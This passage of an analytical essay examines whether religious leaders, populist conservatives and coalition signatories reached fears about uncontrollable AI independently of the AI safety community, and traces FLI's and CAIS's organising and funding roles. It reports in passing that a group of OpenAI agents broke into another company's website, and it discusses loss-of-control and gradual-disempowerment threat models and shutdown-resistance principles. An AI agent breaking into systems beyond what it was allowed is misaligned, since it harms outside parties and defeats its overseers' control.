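The American evangelicals made a claim much closer to the AI safety community's. *Christianity in the Age of AI* had two main signatories, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, who were political allies of President Trump. Moore, who runs a public relations firm, had served on Trump's evangelical advisory board in 2016, and Rodriguez, who leads a national organisation of Hispanic evangelicals, spoke at Trump's first inauguration. They welcomed the rapid development of AI tools for medicine and other practical uses but opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control".

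That clause expresses the fear of losing control, although it doesn't mention extinction or give a probability. Moore and Rodriguez also assume that machines could become smarter than people, a comparison the Vatican thinks is misleading. They add a religious objection of their own, that "virtually all religious traditions" warn against a world where work is no longer necessary.

The evangelical leaders' request was modest. Fox News reports that they wanted Trump to create an advisory council, or give the task to an existing body, so that leaders would consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. Quintanilla, writing for the Christian website Crosswalk, quotes their wish to include "people of faith, ethicists" and others whose main concern is not commercial. They did not ask for a pause, and *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*, by the TIME journalist Perrigo,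 quotes them as telling Trump that America "must win" the AI race, but not "at any cost".

Much of the AI safety community regards that race as a leading cause of the danger. Moore and Rodriguez therefore agreed with the community about the danger but rejected one of its main recommendations. They may have sincerely held both views, or they may have been careful with a president who was determined to beat China and whom they described as leading the world "by Divine Providence". Their warning did carry some political risk, because it was unwelcome to their friends in the White House. Perrigo notes that many of the AI advisers there dismissed the idea that a machine might escape human control.

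Their route to this view leads back to the community. FLI's representatives passed the letter to journalists, and FLI published it on its website. The distinction between useful tools and uncontrollable autonomous machines was also FLI's main message that spring. In March 2025 its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, had published an essay urging companies to build powerful AI tools instead of artificial general intelligence. The letter therefore can't serve as an example of pastors who came to the fear on their own, though none of this proves that FLI drafted it or persuaded anyone who signed it.

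Evangelicals' statements from years earlier provide a rough comparison. In April 2019 the Southern Baptists' public policy arm released a statement of principles on AI. Christianity Today (2019) reported that Russell Moore (not Johnnie Moore), who led the policy arm, said "no issues keep me awake at night" like those around technology and AI. About 65 evangelical leaders endorsed the statement at its launch. The National Christian Foundation quotes their reference to "potential risks posed by AI if used without wisdom and care", so they saw the danger in how people would use it. In the closing article they predicted that AI would far surpass many human abilities, but they told Christians not to fear the future, because nothing that people create could thwart God's plan or replace humanity.

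Southern Baptists took a similar position in June 2023, two weeks after the extinction statement, when their annual meeting resolved to approach AI with hope, neither embracing it uncritically nor rejecting it out of fear.

Evangelical concern about AI is thus at least six years older than the letter, but the warning about uncontrollable machines appears in a document that FLI helped to promote. The comparison is imperfect because different leaders were responsible for each text. Still, the earlier statements show that belief in providence gives evangelicals a ready reason to reject predictions of human extinction. If some of them came to fear uncontrollable machines anyway, the argument can evidently persuade people whose outlook disposes them against it. That counts against the claim that the belief is a product of the AI safety community's homogeneity, even if FLI did the persuading.

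The letter would be stronger evidence if more were known about who declined to sign it. The Christian Post's *Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council* mentions about a dozen prominent leaders, and Fox News counted 18 pastors and faith leaders. The names Moore and Rodriguez list include Doug Clay, head of the large Pentecostal denomination Assemblies of God, and a technical consultant identified only as an evangelical Christian. The United States has many thousands of evangelical leaders, and a list this short could be everyone who agreed to sign or just everyone the organisers knew.

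### Other faiths

Outside these two groups, religious leaders have mostly signed joint statements about AI ethics. Jewish and Muslim representatives signed the Rome Call at the Vatican in January 2023, before the open letters of that spring. Buddhist, Hindu and Shinto leaders were among those who signed it in July 2024 in Hiroshima, a city chosen for its history with a technology that could destroy humanity. The signatories endorsed the principles that AI systems should be transparent, inclusive, accountable, impartial, reliable and secure. Some of them may fear extinction from AI, but signing the Rome Call is not evidence that they do.

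In 2024, the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints published principles for its own use of AI, covering spiritual connection, transparency, privacy and accountability. A Latter-day Saint who worked for an AI organisation signed the evangelical letter in a personal capacity. Neither is a church position on catastrophic risk.

Religious leaders and AI safety groups have found it easier to agree on policy. In November 2025 a group of faith leaders wrote to the leaders of Congress to oppose a plan to override state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), which lobbies for AI regulation, published the letter. Many AI safety advocates opposed the same plan. But someone who wants to protect children from chatbots has as much reason to defend state laws as someone who fears extinction, so an alliance of this kind is weak evidence of what its members believe.

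FLI now pays for some of this cooperation. For example, it has supported a religious outreach project by AI and Faith, a multi-faith network based in Seattle, with the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank. Such a project may help clergy examine the argument properly, including its weak points. But critics will have reason to discount a warning from its participants unless some of them remain unconvinced by the argument.

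### The same warning or a different one

Defenders of the community can cite the clergy as independent support, since they started from ideas about human dignity and idolatry and became alarmed about the same technology. Critics can answer that the clergy's concern is different from the community's, and that campaigners and journalists describe the two as the same.

At least one clear example supports the second reading. Christian Today's *Vatican sees dangers in AI* (2025) reported that the Vatican document referred to Francis's calls for a ban on autonomous weapons, "saying that they pose an 'existential risk' to humanity itself". The Vatican departments had attributed that fear to AI researchers. They took it seriously, so the report had some basis, but it presented the experts' claim as the Vatican's own judgement. A reader who then counted the Vatican and the researchers as separate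 sources would have counted the researchers twice.

If engineers solved the alignment problem, so that highly capable machines always did what people wanted, most of the community's fear of misaligned AI would disappear, but the religious objections would largely remain. Workers could still lose their livelihoods, and lonely people could still turn to a machine in place of God or their neighbours. A perfectly obedient AI might even make the idolatry worse, because it would be much more satisfying to consult.

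Idolatry is a poor premise for predicting that machines will take over, because a believer can accept the Vatican's warning about it and still think that anyone could switch the machine off. In the biblical passages that the Vatican cites, idol-worshippers err by bowing down to something less than themselves. The departments note that AI, unlike the silent idols of the Psalms, can seem to speak, and that this may make it more seductive. But when they warn that humanity could become "enslaved to its own work", they mean that people would be worshipping themselves through something they made.

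The two concerns are closer on the subject of human dignity. The departments warn that as AI becomes more powerful, human labour "may lose its value in the economic realm", and that people are already handing control of the world's resources to machines. In the same month, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment*, which describes how humanity could lose control without any machine rebelling. States and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did all of that work, these institutions would have less reason to consider human interests, and people might never recover their influence.

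Neither text can have been a source for the other, and the Vatican's argument derives from *Rerum Novarum*. This is the best example of independent convergence among the religious statements, but it covers only the first half of the researchers' argument. The Vatican departments fear that people will be impoverished and treated as worthless, but they do not claim that the loss would be permanent. They expect that people can still repair it if they recover a sense of what human beings are for.

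## Populist conservatives in the United States

Few members of the AI safety community are conservatives, so President Trump's populist supporters have little in common with it. Several of them now want the government to test and approve the most powerful AI systems before companies release them. The best known is Steve Bannon, who ran the last months of Trump's 2016 campaign and hosts the podcast *War Room*. He and his correspondent Joe Allen were attacking Silicon Valley's ambitions before they had any known dealings with AI safety groups, but they were not making the same claim as the AI safety community, so their early attacks are not good evidence that they reached its belief independently.

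### Bannon and Allen on transhumanism

Media Matters' *Steve Bannon's latest crackpot theory*, a hostile account by a liberal watchdog, describes *War Room* broadcasts from February 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT. Bannon warned about transhumanism, which he called "a religion of the technocratic elite", and predicted that it would fail its believers as communism had. He also suggested that it was somehow connected with the origin of the coronavirus in a Wuhan laboratory. A guest, Andrew Torba of the social network Gab, said that Silicon Valley wanted to put chips in people's brains, which would turn them into "digital serfs". The danger in this story comes from the aims of the people who own and control the machines, whereas the AI safety community's central fear is that nobody will be able to control them.

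Allen joined *War Room* at about this time. He was a touring concert rigger with a master's degree from Boston University. He had studied cognitive science and human evolution as they relate to religion there, according to Lit Hub's *Joe Allen on Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*. He became the programme's transhumanism editor and wrote a book, *Dark Aeon*, with a foreword by Bannon, which he discussed in The Federalist's *Joe Allen On The 'Dark Aeon' Of Transhumanism* in August 2023. His main objection is theological. He told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that the industry meant to copy the human mind and then build something greater, "a de facto God", which he considered blasphemous.

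Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that in 2025 Allen first met the leaders of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the non-profit behind the 2023 extinction statement. By then he had been writing and broadcasting about transhumanism for about four years, so the meeting can't explain why he opposes transhumanism.

Influence through reading is harder to rule out. Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and anyone who studied transhumanism closely would have come across him. In 2021 Bannon was recommending *Homo Deus*, by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, which retells a scenario where a superintelligent machine exterminates humanity to calculate pi. Both men had probably come across the outline of the community's argument years before they met its campaigners, but they continued to make a different argument.

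Allen told Transformer that he was never convinced AI would bring collective ruin, as the people he calls "doomers" believe, though he thought their warnings could be the basis for a social movement even if they were exaggerated. His partial agreement suggests that he weighed their argument and did not just copy it. But he doubted the catastrophe itself and accepted only the need to resist the AI companies.

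### The moratorium and Hawley's bills

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's main budget bill with a little-noticed provision that would have banned states from regulating AI for ten years. Most of the opposition came after the vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, said she had not known about the provision when she voted for the bill. She objected that it violated states' rights and that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. Woolf also interviewed Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, who was angry that the ban would undo a law her state had just passed to protect children. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas, and 16 other governors defended their power to protect their citizens in a letter that also praised Trump's "vision of American AI dominance".

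Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tried to save the ban by shortening it to five years and adding exemptions. He negotiated this compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, but it collapsed after Bannon and others complained to her office. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

That margin exaggerates the opposition. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that lobbied against the ban, told Woolf that senators had realised "the votes weren't there", and even Cruz eventually voted for removal. Senators could also vote that way without having any opinion about extinction. Some of the campaigners were worried about catastrophe. Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI, for example, divides the movement's concerns into acute harms and existential threats. But the Republicans who fought the ban in public mostly talked about children and states' rights.

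Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, was among the first to call for the ban's defeat, and his bills address several fears about AI. The GUARD Act, which he introduced in October 2025, would stop companies from offering AI companions to children. A bill he sponsors with the Democrat Mark Warner would make large employers report the jobs they cut because of AI. His bill closest to the community's concern is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, sponsored with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. It would require developers to put their most advanced systems through a Department of Energy testing programme before release, and it lists loss of control among the dangers to test for.

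Hawley had heard this argument from some of its most able advocates in July 2023, when he was the senior Republican on a Senate subcommittee that questioned Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei of Anthropic about AI's risks. The idea behind the loss-of-control provisions therefore most likely spread to him from the AI safety community. But he could question the witnesses and did not need their approval, so his agreement is stronger evidence than a follower's would be.

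### A message for national conservatives

In September 2025 Hawley spoke about AI and unemployment at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington, an annual gathering that helped JD Vance become well known. About 1,200 people had registered, including many of the administration's staff. Another speaker, Geoffrey Miller, came from the AI safety community. He is an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico (not the philosopher Miller who wrote about consensus). He published his speech on LessWrong in *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (Geoffrey Miller, 2025), where he told the forum's readers that "we seem to be ignoring many potential allies on the Right" at a time when Republicans controlled the government.

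His speech argued that artificial superintelligence would be ruinous for human survival, education, work, marriage and religion. On survival, he presented the AI safety community's case that nobody understands how the best systems work or how to align them with human interests, and he put the probability of doom well above 50%. He then said that many people seem "weirdly unconcerned" about extinction because they find it speculative or distant, and he spent the rest of the speech on what would happen if humanity survived.

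He adapted this part to his audience. He said that superintelligent tutors would teach children the secular values of the San Francisco Bay Area, and that superintelligent workers would cross the nation's "digital borders", multiply faster than any immigrants and take every job, leaving whole families on welfare. Young people, he said, would prefer artificial partners to spouses, and the industry would worship a "sand-god" made of silicon. He called for a worldwide halt and a campaign to shame anyone who tried to build a superintelligent system.

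A listener could have agreed with nearly all of this without thinking extinction at all likely. Geoffrey Miller, who had long experience of making the case, evidently expected worries about family and faith to be more persuasive than the community's central claim. If many conservatives now say they oppose superintelligence, some may do so because they think it would destroy marriage.

Allen interviewed Geoffrey Miller for *War Room* after the speech, and had recently interviewed Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, about extinction. After the Soares interview, Bannon's audience could hear the AI safety community's case from one of its leaders, so neither they nor Bannon can count as uninfluenced by it.

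On LessWrong, Kaj Sotala commented that he had expected to support an appeal to conservatives in terms they valued, but found that the speech demonised everyone involved in building AI, including much of the AI safety community. It had also named rationalists among the believers in a techno-utopian cult. Sotala feared that sympathetic listeners would now ignore the people who had worked hardest on the problem. Geoffrey Miller replied that laws and treaties would not be enough without moral stigma, and that technical safety research often just made AI companies look responsible. This disagreement makes it unlikely that the community had planned the speech as a joint campaign, but one of its own members still brought the belief to the conference.

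### Humans First

In the summer of 2025 Allen began discussing a new organisation with Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, who run CAIS. Nguyen reports in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute was also courting Allen, and invited him to private meetings in Manhattan and New Orleans. In January 2026 Zhang and a CAIS colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated what became Humans First. CAIS lent the group its starting money. The group described itself as nonpartisan and had a left and a right wing, each with its own leader.

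CAIS staff asked people in AI safety who could lead the right wing. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI and used to organise for the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of 2009, suggested Amy Kremer. Kremer co-founded the movement, set up Women for Trump and helped to organise the rally that preceded the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Steinhauser told Transformer that she inspires other people to act. He recommended her for her skill at gathering crowds, so her recruitment is weak evidence of whether the argument for catastrophe appeals to conservatives.

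Humans First held a series of town halls in March 2026, and the one at St Michael's Church in Manhattan attracted national attention. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reported close to 75 attendees, ranging from Trump supporters to progressive environmentalists. Spitfire News, an independent newsletter, reported more than fifty, most of whom appeared to lean liberal. The three organisers who spoke all came from the left, while Allen sat in a back corner.

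According to Spitfire News, the organisers suggested that AI could surpass human intelligence "and kill us all". One man came because he had read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 bestseller by Yudkowsky and Soares. Other people worried about entry-level jobs, children's learning, electricity prices and patients who took their problems to flattering chatbots. Nearly everyone raised a hand when asked if mass surveillance concerned them. At this event, at least, the fear of extinction came from the organisers and a reader of the AI safety community's best-known book, while most of the others brought their own worries.

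During the meeting David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's chief adviser on AI, shared an essay that called Humans First a front for effective altruism. Elon Musk called the essay "troubling". A month later the group relaunched under Kremer as an organisation of "grassroots conservatives". She told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that the left and the right spoke and organised too differently to work together. In Transformer's view, the criticism from people close to the president was also a large part of the reason for the change. Allen, who had wanted a nonpartisan movement, left the group.

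### The May 2026 letter

The relaunched group's first big success was a letter to Trump in May 2026. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) reported that more than 60 of his allies, including Bannon, had signed it, and WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems* reported that about three dozen of them were church leaders. The signatories asked for an executive order requiring testing and government approval of the most powerful models, which they compared to nuclear materials and aircraft.

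The signatories wanted much the same remedy as many people in AI safety, but their reasons, as reported in the press, were different. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) quotes the letter on systems that could help design bioweapons, break into infrastructure or manipulate financial markets, and on companies that "we cannot trust" to police themselves. An engineered plague could be a catastrophe on the scale the AI safety community fears, but in these examples people use AI to do harm, rather than AI pursuing goals of its own.

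The signatories were also less separate from the AI safety community than the phrase "Trump allies" implies. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* names Geoffrey Miller, Steinhauser and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute among them. These three should not count as evidence of convergence, and the pastors and activists are weaker evidence if they heard about the subject from them.

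### The charge of artificial grassroots

Jordan Schachtel, the conservative writer whose essay Sacks shared, makes the accusation in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*. He argues that effective altruists, whose donors are mostly Bay Area progressives, built Humans First to sell conservatives a programme of censorship. "Astroturf" means a campaign falsely presented as coming from ordinary people.

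Much of Schachtel's account of the group's origin is right. CAIS staff incorporated the group, and CAIS lent it money. The funder now called Coefficient Giving had given CAIS more than $10.5 million by early 2024, according to Transformer, which gets most of its money from the same funder. But Schachtel offers little evidence that the aim was censorship, and the demands in the May letter concerned testing dangerous systems, not restricting speech.

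Kremer denies that anyone is using her. She told the Washington Examiner that Humans First had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz, that she did not know him, and that the group had separated from CAIS before she joined. She told Transformer that she had not heard of effective altruism until a couple of months earlier. Her denial about Moskovitz may be literally true, but it leaves out the loan, which Humans First had still not repaid in summer 2026 and whose size Kremer would not disclose. According to Steinhauser, CAIS staff were also involved in the search that led to her. None of this shows that Kremer is insincere. She says she was drawn in by stories about chatbots manipulating children and helping adults to kill themselves, and such stories can horrify people without a donor's influence.

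Schachtel concedes that the scepticism of Bannon and of Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster, may be genuine and may come from their own religious and political outlook. The campaign's organisers, he writes, "didn't build these views. They harvested them." This concession matters more here than the money does, because if Bannon and Beck reached these views independently, critics can't explain them as a product of the community's homogeneity. But defenders can't treat the campaign's recruits as a fair sample, because the organisers sought out conservatives who already distrusted Silicon Valley, and nobody has counted those who turned them down.

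The protests that Humans First joined in July 2026 had real local support. At one in Kenilworth, New Jersey, more than 30 people turned out in wildfire smoke and heavy rain. Those who spoke to Transformer knew little about Humans First beyond its name. They had come to stop a data centre, which someone might oppose because of noise or electricity bills without having any view on superintelligence. *The hidden left-wing network powering a 'conservative' rebellion* (Schmad, 2026) reported that Humans First had enlisted Green Party figures and activists aligned with the Democrats. By October the group had its own platform, and *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026) highlights two demands that nationalists were already making about other industries.

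In July 2026, Public First Action, an AI safety campaign group, announced a $15 million project to win Republican support for safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). The group's only publicly disclosed donor is Anthropic, which gave $20 million (Transformer, *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*). Concern that Republicans adopt after such a campaign will be weaker evidence that the belief arises outside the AI safety community than concern they held before it.

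### What the critics fear

By autumn 2026 Bannon had come close to the AI safety community's claim. On 15 September, at a Future of Life Institute conference, Senator Bernie Sanders warned that an AI more intelligent than people would escape human control. Bannon followed him on stage and praised him for "a great job of summarizing the risk". Shepard and Birnbaum (2026) report in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* that Bannon wanted Trump to act by executive order because legislation would take too long. He also accused the heads of AI companies of trying to keep the profits and leave the public with the risk.

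Bannon and four other prominent critics have given reasons of several kinds:

| Reason | Who has given it |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Bannon by September 2026; Hawley in one bill; Allen thinks the danger exaggerated |
| Harm to children | Kremer's main reason; Hawley in the GUARD Act; Allen in passing |
| Jobs | Bannon since at least 2025; Hawley in a speech and a bill |
| Theology | Allen's main reason; Bannon since 2021 |
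| Hostility to large technology companies | Allen, Bannon, Hawley and Kremer |

Greene fits none of these categories well. Her complaint about states' rights would apply to a federal ban on state regulation of any subject, though her remark about AI's unknown abilities suggests some unease about how the technology will develop.

The reason most of them share is hostility to the technology companies, which predates their interest in AI. Hawley published *The Tyranny of Big Tech* in 2021. When Kremer took over Humans First, she complained that the billionaires now building AI were the ones who had removed Trump from their platforms. People who already think Silicon Valley is dangerous are likely to believe a warning about its newest product. By Barnett's standard, their agreement adds little evidence because it was easy to predict.

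Bannon's case is a little stronger. He stated his view to his own disadvantage, the day after Trump had publicly dismissed the danger, and he named the same danger as the community does. But before he had contact with AI safety groups, he spoke about a godless elite, and he endorsed the warning about loss of control only after a year in which his programme had given airtime to Soares and Geoffrey Miller. He had also signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute organised.

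### Conservatives who reject the concern

Many conservatives have heard these warnings and dismissed them. In its *America First AI Agenda* (2025), the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, defines the conservative position as ensuring that America leads the world in developing and adopting AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson has said that some guardrails may be necessary but that a moratorium on development would lose the race with China. Innovation Council Action, a pro-Trump group that Sacks welcomed, said it would spend $100 million to promote the president's AI policy, though Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* describes a slow start.

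Self-interest could explain some of this. Sacks and Marc Andreessen, another venture capitalist with influence in the White House, have made careers of investing in technology, so they could be expected to oppose regulation, much as grant recipients could be expected to support it. In Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies, who later signed the May letter, said that Trump's main adviser on AI represented an industry at odds with the president's voters. Self-interest is a poorer explanation for the activists and politicians who expect AI to make America richer. Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act* (2025) found that this was the prevailing Republican view, despite worries about jobs. The activist Charlie Kirk even expected the first job losses to fall on office workers, who increasingly voted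 for Democrats.

Other conservatives are hostile to AI because of who controls it, and would drop their objections if people they trusted were in charge. Rasley, in *Don't Put These Woke Globalists In Charge Of American Artificial Intelligence*, writes that he would not see AI as a threat if a model counted the Bible and the Constitution among its highest values. But nobody yet knows how to instil chosen values reliably, so a Christian superintelligence would worry the AI safety community as much as a progressive one.

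Trump entered the disagreement in September 2026. Amodei had just called for the industry to slow down, partly because a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's website in July. Trump replied on social media that AI risk was a "HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and intelligent president. *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* (Nicastro, 2026) describes how his supporters then made beating China their main argument and blamed effective altruism for all the concern about AI. This was a cruder version of the charge that the concern is a product of the AI safety community's homogeneity.

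Trump had sounded milder in May, when he said that he and Xi Jinping, China's president, had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", according to the Washington Examiner. In the September posts he rejected new federal guardrails. Shepard and Birnbaum wrote that his reasons were AI's importance to the American economy and to the country's lead over China. Neither reason is about whether people could control a machine more capable than themselves.

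## Joint statements and the organisations behind them

Since October 2025, Steve Bannon, Yoshua Bengio, evangelical leaders and trade unionists have signed the same documents about AI, and some of them have shared a stage. Defenders of the AI safety community like to cite these statements and events because they quickly show how varied the people concerned about AI are. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) organised all of them and chose its guests partly for their variety.

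### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published its 30-word *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. In an introductory note, the institute describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

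Besides Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, the first signatories included Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Bannon and Glenn Beck also signed. According to O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, FLI included them to try to reach Trump's supporters. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, also wrote to the heads of all the major American AI developers, though he did not expect them to sign. The number of signatures has since risen to 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

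The Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter that the breadth of signatories to FLI's statement "demonstrates that opinions are changing on the matter". But FLI also wanted to change opinions. Its stated aim was to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. People who signed later could see who had already signed, which can start an information cascade.

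FLI's note also lists the concerns behind the statement: people might become economically obsolete or lose their freedom, dignity or control, national security might suffer, and humanity might even go extinct. Someone could sign because of any one of these concerns. They could even believe that superintelligence would be perfectly safe and sign because they think the public should have a say first.

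Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, FLI's launch announcement, shows how much the signatories' reasons differed. Russell cited AI developers' own warnings of extinction. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that would "groom our kids, turn us all into slop junkies" and make money from advertising. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argued for deferring to AI researchers rather than offering his own assessment of the risk, writing that when they warn of extinction, "prudence demands we listen".

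Some of the comments also resemble one another. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore repeated almost word for word what he had told Trump that May about machines that nobody knows how to control. He and the historian Yuval Noah Harari both called superintelligence "completely unnecessary" and contrasted it with useful AI tools, as FLI does at the start of its note. They may well believe this, but the similar wording suggests a common source.

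The policy is just as open to interpretation. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains that he signed the statement as a demand to stop any step with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence under present conditions. He thinks it would not restrict ordinary AI development. The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that any workable version "would not feel nice to sign", because enforcing it worldwide would take an organisation with almost unchecked power. Scott Alexander answered that people can announce a shared aim first and work out the details later. Tegmark argued that campaigners were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour".

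These are reasonable defences of using a vague statement for campaigning. But as with the 2023 extinction statement, a signature doesn't show how likely the signatory thinks a catastrophe is or what they think would cause it.

### New Orleans and the Pro-Human AI Declaration

In January 2026, FLI brought about 90 people to a Marriott in New Orleans. Nguyen reports that they did not know who else was coming until they walked into the room, where church leaders and conservative academics sat beside union representatives. Nguyen dates the meeting to early January, but *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which came out of the meeting, dates it to 26–28 January.

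Nobody from the AI industry was invited. Emilia Javorsky of FLI called this "a very deliberate design choice", because she had seen corporate interests dominate similar events. FLI had taken the opposite approach in 2017, when Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the principles it drew up at a conference in Asilomar, California. Leaving the companies out protected the discussion from their influence, but it also excluded some of the people most likely to argue that the danger was exaggerated.

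The AI safety community, by contrast, was well represented. FLI's event page for the Declaration lists roughly a hundred people, including event staff. At least 12 worked for FLI, and another seven for MIRI, the Center for AI Safety, the protest group PauseAI US or AI Impacts. They included Nate Soares and Katja Grace, who leads the surveys of machine learning researchers. The page also lists Jeremy Ornstein as a strategist for the Center for AI Safety; NBC News later quoted him as an organiser at the Humans First town hall in Manhattan. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, says in his biography on the page that he initiated the 2023 extinction statement. Others listed came from the conservative Heritage Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union, parents' groups and the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints.

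In *Keep the Future Human*, an account written for the G20 Interfaith Forum, Richardson describes a meeting where participants discussed wealth and power, human dignity, and freedom and privacy. Anthony Aguirre of FLI opened it by warning that superintelligence would absorb power instead of distributing it. Richardson does not mention anyone discussing extinction.

Every principle in the Declaration won the approval of at least 94% of those attending. The choice of guests explains this better than the presence of 19 staff from AI safety groups. By Nguyen's account, the guests came from organisations that were fed up with large technology companies, and such people would find most of the principles hard to oppose. Even if all 19 safety staff voted for the least popular principle, more than nine in ten of the other guests must have done so too.

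FLI published the Declaration on 4 March 2026. The press release, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human”* (Hardin, 2026), describes a coalition that wrote the text in several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, though FLI wrote the preamble. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped with the drafting but couldn't attend. She told Nguyen that her union and FLI had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it". If so, the union had its own reasons for wanting limits on AI, but her example was its guidelines for using AI in schools.

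The Declaration has 33 principles. One repeats the October statement's demand almost word for word, and others call for off-switches and forbid systems that resist shutdown, so the Declaration does address loss of control. The rest cover matters such as monopolies, privacy, children's attachment to chatbots and criminal penalties for executives. The word "extinction" does not appear. Signatories need only "agree with the spirit" of the principles, and 908 people, including Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, and 313 organisations have signed.

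One signatory seems to doubt a premise of the argument for catastrophe. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest American union federation, added a statement that put work at the centre of the debate. It urged people to recognise AI's limitations, because the technology "does not supersede the knowledge, experience, and hands-on work" that many jobs require. The AI safety community, by contrast, fears systems that would surpass people at nearly everything. FLI at first listed the whole AFL-CIO as a signatory, and The Verge corrected Nguyen's article after it emerged that only the institute had signed.

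### Sanders and Bannon in Washington

Bannon praised Bernie Sanders's warning about loss of control at FLI's Pro-Human Assembly, held in Washington on 15 September 2026. Curi (2026), in *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*, names other speakers, some with quite different concerns. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, wanted Congress to protect children. Weingarten praised an agreement with Microsoft about the use of students' data. Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic over safety fears, had concerns closer to those of the AI safety community.

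Sanders and Bannon disagreed about China. Curi (2026) reports in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" AI from the Chinese Communist Party, denying it chips and access to American technology, before regulating AI at home.

Their disagreement suggests they may not fear quite the same thing. If nobody can control a superintelligent machine, it matters little which country builds it, and stopping its development requires China's cooperation. If the danger is that the wrong people will own the machine, cutting off China is an obvious first step. Bannon could consistently fear both, since a weaker Chinese industry would give the United States more room to slow down. But his priorities fit a fear of Chinese power better than one of an uncontrollable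 machine.

*Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the Assembly. Sanders had arranged for Hinton, Tegmark and the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra to brief senators privately that same day, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026). The weekend before, some of the most powerful people in the AI industry had endorsed slowing down. Warren could have been responding to any of these events or to none of them, so the timing doesn't show that FLI persuaded her.

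### What a varied list can show

An organiser who wants a varied list of signatories can nearly always get one. Suppose, for illustration, that only 2% of prominent conservatives feared superintelligence and that FLI approached 200 of them. The probability that at least one would sign is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. If 20% shared the fear, the probability would be practically 100%. A list with at least one conservative is therefore only about 1.02 times as likely in the second case as in the first, so it is very weak evidence that the fear is common among conservatives. The same reasoning applies to a bishop or a general.

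The proportion of invited people who signed would be much more informative than the number who signed. Forty acceptances from 200 invitations would be typical if 20% of those invited shared the fear and almost impossible if 2% did. FLI gives the number who signed, but not the number who declined.

Bannon, Beck, Rice, Moore and Walter Kim, who leads the National Association of Evangelicals, signed both the October statement and the March Declaration, and Bannon then spoke at the Assembly. Citing all three as separate signs of convergence therefore counts some people more than once.

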